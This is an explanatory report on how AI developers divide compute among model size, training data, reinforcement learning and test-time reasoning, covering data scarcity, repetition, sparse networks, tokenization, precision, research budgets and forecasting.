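**Memory and speed** usually strengthen the case for small models. At 16 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and needs at least two 80-gigabyte chips, while a 35-billion-parameter model takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on one chip, with little room left for users' text. A sparse model saves less memory than compute, because its inactive parameters must still be stored. Small models also tend to respond faster. Epoch AI points out that output at human reading speed used to be fast enough, but that agents working through many steps benefit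 from much faster output. Sardana and colleagues assume that equally good models attract equal demand, but note that a faster one may attract more.

The developer also has to choose the model's size before knowing how many people will use it. In the table above, the 20-billion-parameter model is the best choice for 100 trillion served tokens. If it served only 1 trillion, perhaps because a better model soon replaced it, the developer would have spent 2.7 times as much compute as necessary. Choosing 70 billion parameters and then serving 100 trillion tokens would be almost as wasteful. The 35-billion-parameter model is a safer choice, since it takes about 16 percent more compute than the best model in the table at 1 trillion served tokens and about 30 percent more at 100 trillion.

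## What changes when data is scarce or the network is sparse?

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter assumes unlimited fresh text, a dense network (one that uses every parameter for every token), a particular way of splitting text into tokens, and a fixed number format. Changing any of these can change the best ratio. A developer that runs short of text can usually train on the same text about four times with little loss in model quality. Sparse networks do best with more tokens per active parameter than dense ones, and the best ratio falls when each token holds more text. Using fewer bits per number makes the best model slightly larger, but mostly reduces the computing resources each operation needs.

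### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people, and revised the estimate in 2024. They used Google's index to measure the searchable web, and put it at about 250 billion pages. A page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token covers about 4 bytes, so

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 = 440 trillion tokens.

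Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the median to 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to train on. Based on filtering experiments, the team judged that after removing duplicates, developers could use 10 to 40 percent of it without making their models much worse. The team then multiplied the remainder by 3 to 5, because developers can train on the same text more than once. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, puts the result at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. That figure counts repeated text, so it corresponds to 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text.

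The estimate has changed a lot before. In 2022, the team estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use them up by 2024. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than collections of books and papers, and that repeating data does little harm at first. These two findings account for most of the thirtyfold increase in the estimate.

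The revised paper projects that a single training run will use the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. A compute-optimal run of that size would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers trained on five times as many tokens per parameter, they would reach the limit about a year earlier, at 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

The largest known run is still well short of that. Our World in Data puts GPT-6 Astra at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI has not said how much text it used, but a dense model with 20 tokens per parameter would have needed

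D = √(20 × 9.4 × 10^26 / 6) = 56 trillion tokens.

Training compute would have to grow another 53-fold to reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP. It would get there in 2029 if it grew 4- to 5-fold a year, or in 2031 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, both within the original range. But 56 trillion tokens is already close to the low end of the estimate for distinct, usable text, so the leading developers may have to repeat much of their data long before they use all 300 trillion tokens.

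There are few independent checks on the estimated stock of training data. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* reports that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still gives a range of 2026 to 2032 for when it will run out, but this range matches the 2024 projection and probably comes from it.

Including private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook could bring the raw stock of text to about 3 quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Using the text would also violate people's privacy. Paying people to write more would be far too expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

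A developer with no more text could still train a larger model on what it has, but the benefit is limited. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, training on 300 trillion tokens adds 0.011 to the loss, however large the model is. With unlimited text, a developer could reach the lowest loss possible on 300 trillion tokens by using about 56 times the compute of a compute-optimal run on that many tokens. Epoch AI puts this limit at about 100 times. At recent growth rates, training compute would increase by either factor in roughly three years.

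### What is a repeated token worth?

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports results from more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some trained for as many as 1,500 epochs (passes through the training data). In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 178 billion distinct tokens, and another of the same size went through 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher.

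The team replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of repetitions after the first pass,

**D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*)).**

R\* is a fitted constant, about 15, that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. When R is small, D′ is almost equal to the total number of tokens processed. As R grows, D′ approaches 16U, so by this formula, repeating a dataset endlessly helps no more than training once on a fresh dataset 16 times its size.

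| Passes through the text | Equivalent fresh text | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 × U | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 91% |
| 8 | 6.6 × U | 80% |
| 16 | 10.5 × U | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 × U | 36% |

The formula also implies that a developer with a fixed amount of text should put most of any extra compute into more epochs, because extra parameters lose their value faster than extra epochs. In a test with 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a model 27 percent smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends, trained for more epochs, had a lower loss than a model of the recommended size.

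The formula never predicts harm from repetition, but in practice loss can start to rise again as data is repeated. It predicted far lower loss than models trained for 44 epochs actually reached. The formula also applies only to repeating the whole dataset. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1 percent of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, and compared each with models of the same size trained once on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after

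**R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs,**

where D counts repeated tokens too. That gives 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 at 300. Muennighoff's formula doesn't reach the same point until about 25 epochs.

The cost of repetition depended mainly on the number of repetitions and on how much distinct text there was per parameter. Chai and Xiong measured loss in bits per byte of text, and found that repetition raised it by

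0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = R × N/U.

With a fixed collection of text, a larger model has less distinct text per parameter, so it should be trained for fewer epochs, or passes through the text. In a separate set of runs, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed.

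This formula may overestimate the penalty for large models. For Muennighoff's model with 8.7 billion parameters, z is 0.59 and the predicted penalty is 0.012 bits per byte. That is probably more than 1 percent of the model's loss, at least twice the increase that Muennighoff and colleagues measured. In both studies, the second epoch is almost as good as new text. Their results differ for later epochs, but the difference matters mostly to developers planning eight epochs or more.

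The two studies also differ on what to do with extra compute. Chai and Xiong conclude that a developer with fixed text should increase model size and epochs at about the same rate, keeping 16 to 24 tokens per parameter. With 500 million distinct tokens, their fit gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, extra compute makes the model worse, whether it goes into size or epochs.

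### Using more compute on the same text

That limit depends on the training recipe. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With the usual recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted.

Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, which makes it harder for a model to memorize its training text. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs tuned together, loss fell steadily as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the size the Chinchilla rule would recommend for that amount of text.

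The team then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model learns somewhat different things from the same text, so the averaged prediction is better than any single model's. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the team projected for a single model of unlimited size.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best loss | Text the usual recipe would need |
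|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe, tuned | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.3 times as much |
| Also an unlimited number of models | 3.17 | 5.2 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best ensemble the team trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The usual recipe in this comparison already repeats its data, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

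They require a lot of compute, however. If each of the five models trained for 16 epochs, as the team's tuning rule suggests, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, about 11,000 times the 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP needed to train a compute-optimal model once on 200 million tokens. The method therefore suits a developer that has plenty of chips but has run out of text, and it is a poor choice for anyone who can still get more data.

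The fitted curves predict that the savings in data will stay about the same on larger datasets, but the largest dataset tested had 1.6 billion tokens, and Trinity Large trained on 10,000 times as many. The method may be useful sooner in specialized fields where good text is already scarce. When an already trained model was trained further on mathematical text, an ensemble given 4 billion tokens beat a single model given 73 billion with the standard settings.

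### Code and synthetic text

Other kinds of data can replace some of the missing text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of an 84-billion-token dataset with Python code and saw no decline on 19 language tasks. Performance fell quickly when code made up more than half of the data. They suggest doubling a dataset with code and training on it for four epochs, which would provide eight times as many useful tokens as the original text.

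Models can also write training data. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues describe the evidence on the value of this synthetic data as mixed. Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier ones can make their text more uniform and less realistic. Synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where software can check the answers.

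Mixing synthetic text with real text seems to avoid much of the damage. Kim and colleagues generated text with a model of 300 million parameters, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model clearly outperformed the one that generated the text. When an ensemble of eight models generated the text, a single small model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

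This result is surprising because the first model had learned only from the same 200 million tokens, so its synthetic text could not add new facts. That text must have helped the second model make better use of the original. Like ensembling, the method uses extra compute to learn more from the same data, but it probably can't replace text about subjects the original data doesn't cover. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) goes further and trains the generating model specifically to write useful pretraining text from human documents.

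### Sparse networks

In a mixture of experts, some of each layer's parameters belong to separate blocks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in 2025, has 384 experts in most layers and sends each token to 8 of them. It has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

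Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. With N as the number of active parameters,

C = 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) = 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

The inactive parameters let the model store more knowledge and handle different tokens differently, so a scaling law for sparse networks has to include both the total and active parameter counts, or the active count and the degree of sparsity.

A simple case shows how this changes the best split. Suppose that adding experts makes a network perform like a dense one with four times its active parameters. The size term in the Chinchilla formula becomes A/(4N)^α, where N counts only active parameters. Repeating the earlier derivation with this term multiplies the best N by

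4^(−α/(α+β)) = 4^(−0.487) = 0.51.

With Gopher's compute budget, the best dense model has 72 billion parameters and trains on 1.3 trillion tokens, while the best sparse model has 37 billion active parameters and trains on 2.6 trillion. The ratio rises from 18 to about 72 tokens per active parameter. A dense model would need four times the compute to match the sparse model's loss.

Experiments support the direction of this change. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula relating active parameters, tokens and number of experts to more than 280 training runs. They found that as the number of experts grows, a developer should use fewer active parameters and more tokens. A sparse model with E experts, where E is at most eight, can beat a compute-optimal dense model with the same total number of parameters if it trains on E times as many tokens. Sparse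 networks can therefore use limited memory well, although many developers had assumed the opposite.

Moonshot used its own scaling law to choose how sparse Kimi K2 should be. It defined sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number used for each token, and kept the number used constant. Reaching the same loss took 1.69 times as much compute at a sparsity of 8 as at 48, 1.39 times as much at 16, and 1.15 times as much at 32. Moonshot stopped at 48 because more experts make a model harder to store and to run across many chips. If the same ratio held for the full model, a version with a sparsity of 8 would have needed about 5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^24 to reach the same loss.

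Sparse networks also use up text faster. If GPT-6 Astra had the fourfold advantage assumed above, the number of tokens in its best split would rise from 56 trillion to about 110 trillion, which is more than the estimated supply of distinct, usable text. Compute-optimal training would exhaust the 300 trillion tokens with about a quarter of the compute that Villalobos and colleagues projected for dense models.

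### Why tokens per parameter is not a constant

A vocabulary with longer tokens represents the same text with fewer of them, so a ratio of tokens to parameters measured with one vocabulary may be wrong for another. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with nearly 1,000 models that group bytes into tokens inside the network, so they could vary the average token length from 1 to 12 bytes without changing the number of parameters.

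The best number of tokens per parameter changed with token length, but the best number of bytes per parameter stayed close to 60 for English. If B is the amount of text in bytes and T the average number of bytes per token, then D = B/T and

C = 6N × B/T.

Setting B = 60N gives

**N = √(C·T/360).**

With a budget of 10^20 FLOP:

| Bytes per token | Parameters | Text | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
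|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 billion | 32 billion bytes | 32 billion | 60 |
| 4 | 1.05 billion | 63 billion bytes | 16 billion | 15 |
| 8 | 1.49 billion | 89 billion bytes | 11 billion | 7.5 |

Longer tokens reduce the compute needed to process each byte, and the developer should divide the compute saved equally between a larger model and more text. The same pattern appeared in 320 models with ordinary vocabularies.

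Longer tokens can make a model worse, because it does less calculation for each piece of text. The lowest loss came at about 3.7 bytes per token with 10^20 FLOP and about 3.3 with 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Llama 3's widely used vocabulary averages 4.57 bytes per token on the same English text. At the largest budget, disabling 90 percent of that vocabulary lowered the loss by only about 0.15 percent. Shorter tokens also make a model of a given size more expensive to run, so developers have little reason to switch.

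The best ratio of training bytes to parameters also varies by language. It was 58 for French but about 96 for Russian and Hindi, whose scripts use more bytes to express the same content. Inserting a meaningless byte after every byte of English text raised the best ratio from 62 to 91. It should have doubled to 124 if only the information in the text mattered.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Byte Language Models* for models that read single bytes. The best split for these models used about 3.2 times as many bytes per parameter as the best split for models with an ordinary vocabulary. If the ratio were constant, the two would be equal. But the byte models also had extra input features and spent the first 30 percent of training on groups of four bytes, so the two kinds of model differed in more than token length. The best ratio probably depends on these design choices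 too, so 60 bytes per parameter is a starting point for tests by a developer that changes its vocabulary.

### Fewer bits per number

Shorter number formats make training faster, but they round every number more coarsely, which can raise the loss. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured the trade-off with more than 465 training runs. They found that lower precision acts like a reduction in model size. For parameters stored in P bits during training, the effective number is

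**N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ)),**

where γ is a fitted constant. The loss from removing a bit is tiny at 16 bits and grows quickly below about 6.

Low precision shifts the best split in the opposite direction from adding experts. If it makes a model perform like one with 80 percent of its parameters, then by the derivation above the best model is about 11 percent larger and trains on correspondingly fewer tokens. When the team assumed that the compute used by an operation is proportional to the number of bits, and chose size, data and precision together, the best precision was 7 to 8 bits at any budget. By that estimate, 16-bit training wastes compute, and 4-bit training requires too much extra size to be worthwhile.

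Kumar and colleagues also studied models trained at high precision and compressed afterwards. For a given model size, compression raised the loss more when the model had trained on more tokens, so extra pretraining could eventually make the compressed model worse. This resembles Springer's finding that random noise does more damage to overtrained models. A developer that plans to serve a small model in 4 bits should therefore test the compressed version before deciding how long to train.

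Later training runs support the case for 8 bits. In 2024, DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic when training DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model with 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. In smaller tests, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

The case against 4-bit training has weakened. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format. It scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and an 8-bit version scored 62.62 percent. Kumar's largest models had only 1.7 billion parameters, trained on at most 26 billion tokens, and used simpler rounding. Nvidia gave each group of 16 numbers its own scale and kept the most sensitive layers at higher precision. The best number of bits therefore depends on the rounding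 method, and better methods let developers do more training with the same chips.

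## How is compute divided between pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning at use?

Developers used to divide their compute mainly between a larger model and more text. They can now also use it for reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining, or to let the model reason for longer about each question. No accepted formula divides compute among all these uses. More RL raises a model's scores along a fairly predictable curve, which levels off for any one model and set of problems. A smaller model that reasons for longer can replace a larger one on problems the smaller model sometimes solves, but longer reasoning does little for problems it almost never solves.

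### How reinforcement learning spends compute

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts a problem with a checkable answer several times, writing a long chain of reasoning before each solution. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

The best-documented example is ScaleRL, a training recipe from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). In the standard set-up, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems before an update. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model solves a problem in 4 of the 16 attempts, the average score is 0.25, and subtracting that average makes each right attempt count as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns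 nothing from them, so ScaleRL leaves such problems out of the update. It also permanently drops any problem that the model already solves at least 90 percent of the time.

Reinforcement learning takes much more compute per piece of feedback than pretraining, where the model gets feedback on every token it predicts. An attempt can run to 14,336 tokens and produces a single score. At 8N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters, a full-length attempt by a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10^14 FLOP.

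Counting FLOP also understates the share of chip time spent generating the attempts, because chips run at low utilization when they generate text. Generation takes a quarter of the FLOP, but it would take 57 percent of the chip time if it ran at 10 percent utilization and training ran at 40 percent.

Developers usually assign some GPUs to generating attempts and others to training. In a common arrangement, the generators finish a whole batch before the trainers use it, which leaves chips idle. ScaleRL instead sends new parameters to the generators after every update, even mid-attempt, and makes the trainers wait only if they get eight updates ahead. In tests, this method reached about the same final performance with less compute.

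### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with RL compute. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, they measured its pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)**

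R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. For ScaleRL, A was 0.61 and B was about 2. With B = 2, the formula gives:

| RL compute | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
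| Half of C_mid | 20% |
| C_mid | 50% |
| 2 × C_mid | 80% |
| 4 × C_mid | 94% |
| 10 × C_mid | 99% |

The ceiling depends on the RL recipe. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is sensitive to this mismatch. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer attempts or using larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a developer that compared only short runs would pick the wrong settings. Many other choices, such as how to normalize the scores, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

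However, these effects overlap. Reversing one choice at a time in the finished recipe barely changed the ceiling, so a fix that helps a weak recipe a lot may add little to a strong one.

The RL budget a developer should choose also depends on the starting model, including its size. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The comparison leaves out pretraining, so it doesn't show that the larger model used less compute overall.

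### A ceiling compared with a power law

The RL curve and the scaling laws for loss are more alike than their shapes suggest. Rearranging the formula gives the distance left to the ceiling:

A − R = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C/C_mid)^B).

When C is much larger than C_mid, this distance shrinks roughly as the power law C^−B. With B = 2, ten times the compute removes about 99 percent of the remaining distance. The loss above E in pretraining shrinks far more slowly. By Chinchilla's published constants, ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of it.

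Returns from RL therefore diminish much sooner than returns from pretraining, though the comparison slightly favors pretraining. Khatri's curve describes one model trained repeatedly on the same problems, while the Chinchilla law assumes that the model grows and trains on fresh text. A fixed model pretrained on a fixed dataset would also stop improving. To keep gaining from RL, a developer has to raise the curve's ceiling by improving the recipe, starting from a better model or finding more useful problems.

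The two laws also apply to different quantities. A pass rate can't exceed 100 percent, so any formula for it has to level off. Khatri and colleagues tried a power law, but the S-curve gave more stable fits, provided they left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours.

### How well the curve predicts

In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. For Scout, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. Both runs stayed close to the predictions. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested an error margin of 0.02 for the curve's ceiling.

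ScaleRL's extrapolations are short, by factors of two and almost three, and each one continues a run already under way. Marin's forecast for Delphi covered a factor of 300 and a much larger model. ScaleRL's results are good evidence that a developer can predict the final result halfway through a run and compare recipes before committing to full runs, but they provide little evidence about an RL run a hundred times larger.

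Other researchers use a simpler formula, in which each doubling of RL compute adds the same number of percentage points:

R = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref),

where b and C_ref are constants. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two and finds that both fit the measured range almost perfectly. Extrapolations to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. Most RL runs also end long before the plateau appears.

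The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to measure from a run that stops in the middle of the curve. That part is nearly straight when the compute axis is logarithmic, so a straight line fits the run about as well as an S-curve does. The two formulas give very different forecasts for ten or a hundred times the compute, and the run's data aren't enough to tell which is right.

### How much training compute goes to RL?

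DeepSeek has published one of the few exact figures. RL for its DeepSeek-R1-Zero model took 100,000 hours on H800 chips, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 percent of pretraining compute. For the two largest American examples, they give only ratios. They cite OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from its reasoning model o1 to o3, and xAI for a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

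The effect of a tenfold increase in RL compute depends on the starting point. If RL began at 3.75 percent of pretraining compute, as in R1-Zero, and pretraining stayed the same, one tenfold increase would bring RL to 27 percent of the total. Another would bring it to 79 percent. After that, RL compute could grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. Rapid growth in RL compute is therefore partly a one-time catch-up, and forecasts that extend it for many years will be too high.

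Estimates of how far RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute are rough. Some outside observers guess that RL nearly matched pretraining for Grok 4, and perhaps for GPT-5. The public figures for 2026 don't show how the two compare, because Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 Claude models includes RL without separating it from pretraining, and OpenAI's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra covers only pretraining.

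The growth of RL may also have affected model size. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously used about 100 times as much compute for each whole-number generation as for the one before. Each RL attempt takes less compute with a smaller model, so a developer that plans to do a lot of RL has a reason to pretrain a smaller one. But Scout's results give a reason to pretrain a larger one, because a stronger model can need less RL to reach the same pass rate. Developers have no equivalent of the Chinchilla rule for this choice, and Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a law that covers pretraining compute, model size and RL data together.

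### When longer reasoning replaces a larger model

A trained model can use extra compute on a question by writing a longer chain of reasoning, revising its first answer, or making many separate attempts and having a scoring model pick the best.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, compared ways of using compute at test time on 500 competition problems from high-school mathematics. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often their model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, solved each one. Revising an answer tended to suit the easier problems, where the first answer was often nearly right. Separate attempts or a step-by-step search worked better on harder problems because these needed different approaches. With about a quarter of the compute, choosing the method by difficulty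 could match the usual approach of sampling many answers and keeping the best.

That saving excludes the compute used to judge difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem. A practical system would need to judge difficulty with much less compute.

The team then compared the model with one about 14 times as large, giving both the same total compute for pretraining and use. Suppose both models pretrain on X tokens, and users would normally need Y tokens of answers. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can multiply its answer tokens by a factor k, where

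6NX + 2NYk = M(6NX + 2NY)

**k = M + 3(M − 1)·X/Y.**

For M = 14, this gives:

| Answer tokens, relative to pretraining tokens | Tokens the smaller model can use per answer |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 404 times as many |
| Equal | 53 times as many |
| Ten times | 18 times as many |

Training a smaller model saves pretraining compute that can be used for extra reasoning, and answering fewer questions leaves more of it for each one. Snell and colleagues found that when there were few questions, a smaller model with extra reasoning often did better than a larger model. With heavier use, the smaller model still did better on easy questions, but the larger model did better on hard ones. Extra reasoning hardly helped on the hardest questions.

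The probability of success over repeated attempts explains much of this pattern. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 53 attempts, a 5 percent chance of success per attempt becomes a 93 percent chance of at least one success, but a 0.01 percent chance becomes only about 0.5 percent. Making many attempts also helps only if there is a way to identify the right one.

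The comparison favors the smaller model in one respect, because the larger model got no extra reasoning, though a developer could let it reason for longer too. The models also needed special training to revise and check answers. Longer reasoning can't supply facts that a model never learned, and Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because the main difficulty there is drawing inferences from knowledge the model already has.

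*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with a well-chosen reasoning method, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a standard mathematics test, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on two such tests. The best method depended on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters on four sets of reasoning problems, generating more than 30 billion tokens. No method was always best, but with the best method for each type of model, performance kept rising with compute. Developers can therefore expect some benefit from more reasoning, but a method that works for one model may not give another the same gain.

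### Choosing size, data and attempts together

Snell's comparison took both models as given. Roberts and colleagues asked instead which model a developer should train if it knows in advance that the model will make several attempts at each question. They added a term for the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ**

Here L measures how unlikely the model is to give the right answer in k attempts. The developer has a training budget of 6ND and a separate budget of 2Nk for each token position in an answer. With both budgets fixed, choosing N also determines D and k. A larger model gets fewer tokens in training and fewer attempts in use, so at the best split

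α × size term = β × data term + γ × attempts term.

The Chinchilla condition has no term for attempts. Adding one makes the size term larger at the optimum, and because that term shrinks as the model grows, the optimal model is smaller.

Roberts and colleagues also predicted accuracy directly, which requires knowing how difficulty varies between questions. Suppose a model always solves one question and never solves another. Its average success rate is 50 percent, and using that average to calculate the chance of at least one success in ten attempts gives 99.9 percent, when the true figure is still 50 percent. The team therefore fitted a distribution of success rates across questions. With both approaches, they found that developers should train much smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

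The direction is convincing, but the exact ratios at large scale are not. The team fitted its formulas to 106 models with at most 901 million parameters and 120 billion tokens, then extended them to 10^25 FLOP, at least 15,000 times the compute of any model in the fit. Because the training and answering budgets are separate, developers also can't use the formulas to work out how much compute to move from one to the other.

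That decision depends partly on how much the model will be used. In the earlier example, halving the size of Chinchilla saved compute only after about 9 billion short chatbot requests. If each answer took 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the smaller model would start saving compute after 250 million requests.

### Experiments take most of the research budget

Final training runs are a small part of what a leading lab spends on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Experiments used more of OpenAI's compute that year than final training runs and serving customers combined, according to Epoch AI's summary.

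The total comes from press reports, while the cost of the final runs is Epoch AI's own estimate for models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Epoch counts only the run that produced each released version, not the trial runs used to prepare for it. A separate Epoch analysis lists reported research compute costs of $3 billion and $1 billion under two headings whose meaning is unclear. If the total were $4 billion, the share for final runs would be about 12 percent instead of 10, so the conclusion holds with either total. It still relies on Epoch's estimates of training costs and covers only one company in one year.

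OpenAI's budget has since grown. Epoch AI cites reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. The estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1.3 billion on H100s running at the speed Meta achieved, at $2 per chip-hour. That is less than 3 percent of the planned 2026 spending, although the $50 billion also pays for serving customers.

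Labs spend so much on experiments because researchers can't tell which ideas work without testing them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI tools made researchers four times as productive and compute stayed fixed, progress would be only 2.1 times as fast. If compute also quadrupled, progress would be four times as fast. A lab whose researchers become more productive therefore has a reason to buy more compute for experiments. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, but the argument holds as long as labor and compute can't fully replace each other.

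A rival that learns from the leader which methods work can skip many of the leader's experiments. Epoch AI points out that such a rival could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost.

Anthropic released a different kind of breakdown in September 2026, as part of a proposal for measuring the pace of AI development. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company tracks its compute allocation partly because compute is one of the easiest research inputs to verify. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that safety research used about 6 percent of the company's compute for AI research and development from July 13 to 20. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the compute that runs safety classifiers. Safety research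 also tends to need less compute than training a leading model, so the percentage is a poor measure of overall effort.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 describes it as the share for safety when counting only AI-based research and development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work of every kind. Either way, the figures cover a single week and don't show how much compute went to pretraining, RL or serving customers.

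## What can a forecaster infer from compute growth?

A forecaster can infer the rough long-run pace of AI progress from compute growth, but not how capable a particular model is or when models will gain a particular ability. The forecaster first has to convert training compute into effective compute, because better methods and data make each operation more useful. The next steps are to convert effective compute into loss, and loss into abilities. Each conversion adds uncertainty. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures showing that loss and ability can diverge for years.

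### From training compute to effective compute

If methods are three times as efficient as they were a year ago, a run of 10^26 FLOP today has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is the amount last year's methods would need to reach the same performance.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), gives the standard estimate of the yearly gain in efficiency. They fitted a scaling law that included the year to more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Methods therefore became about 2.8 times as efficient each year (range 1.8 to 5.3), close to the threefold figure that Epoch AI uses.

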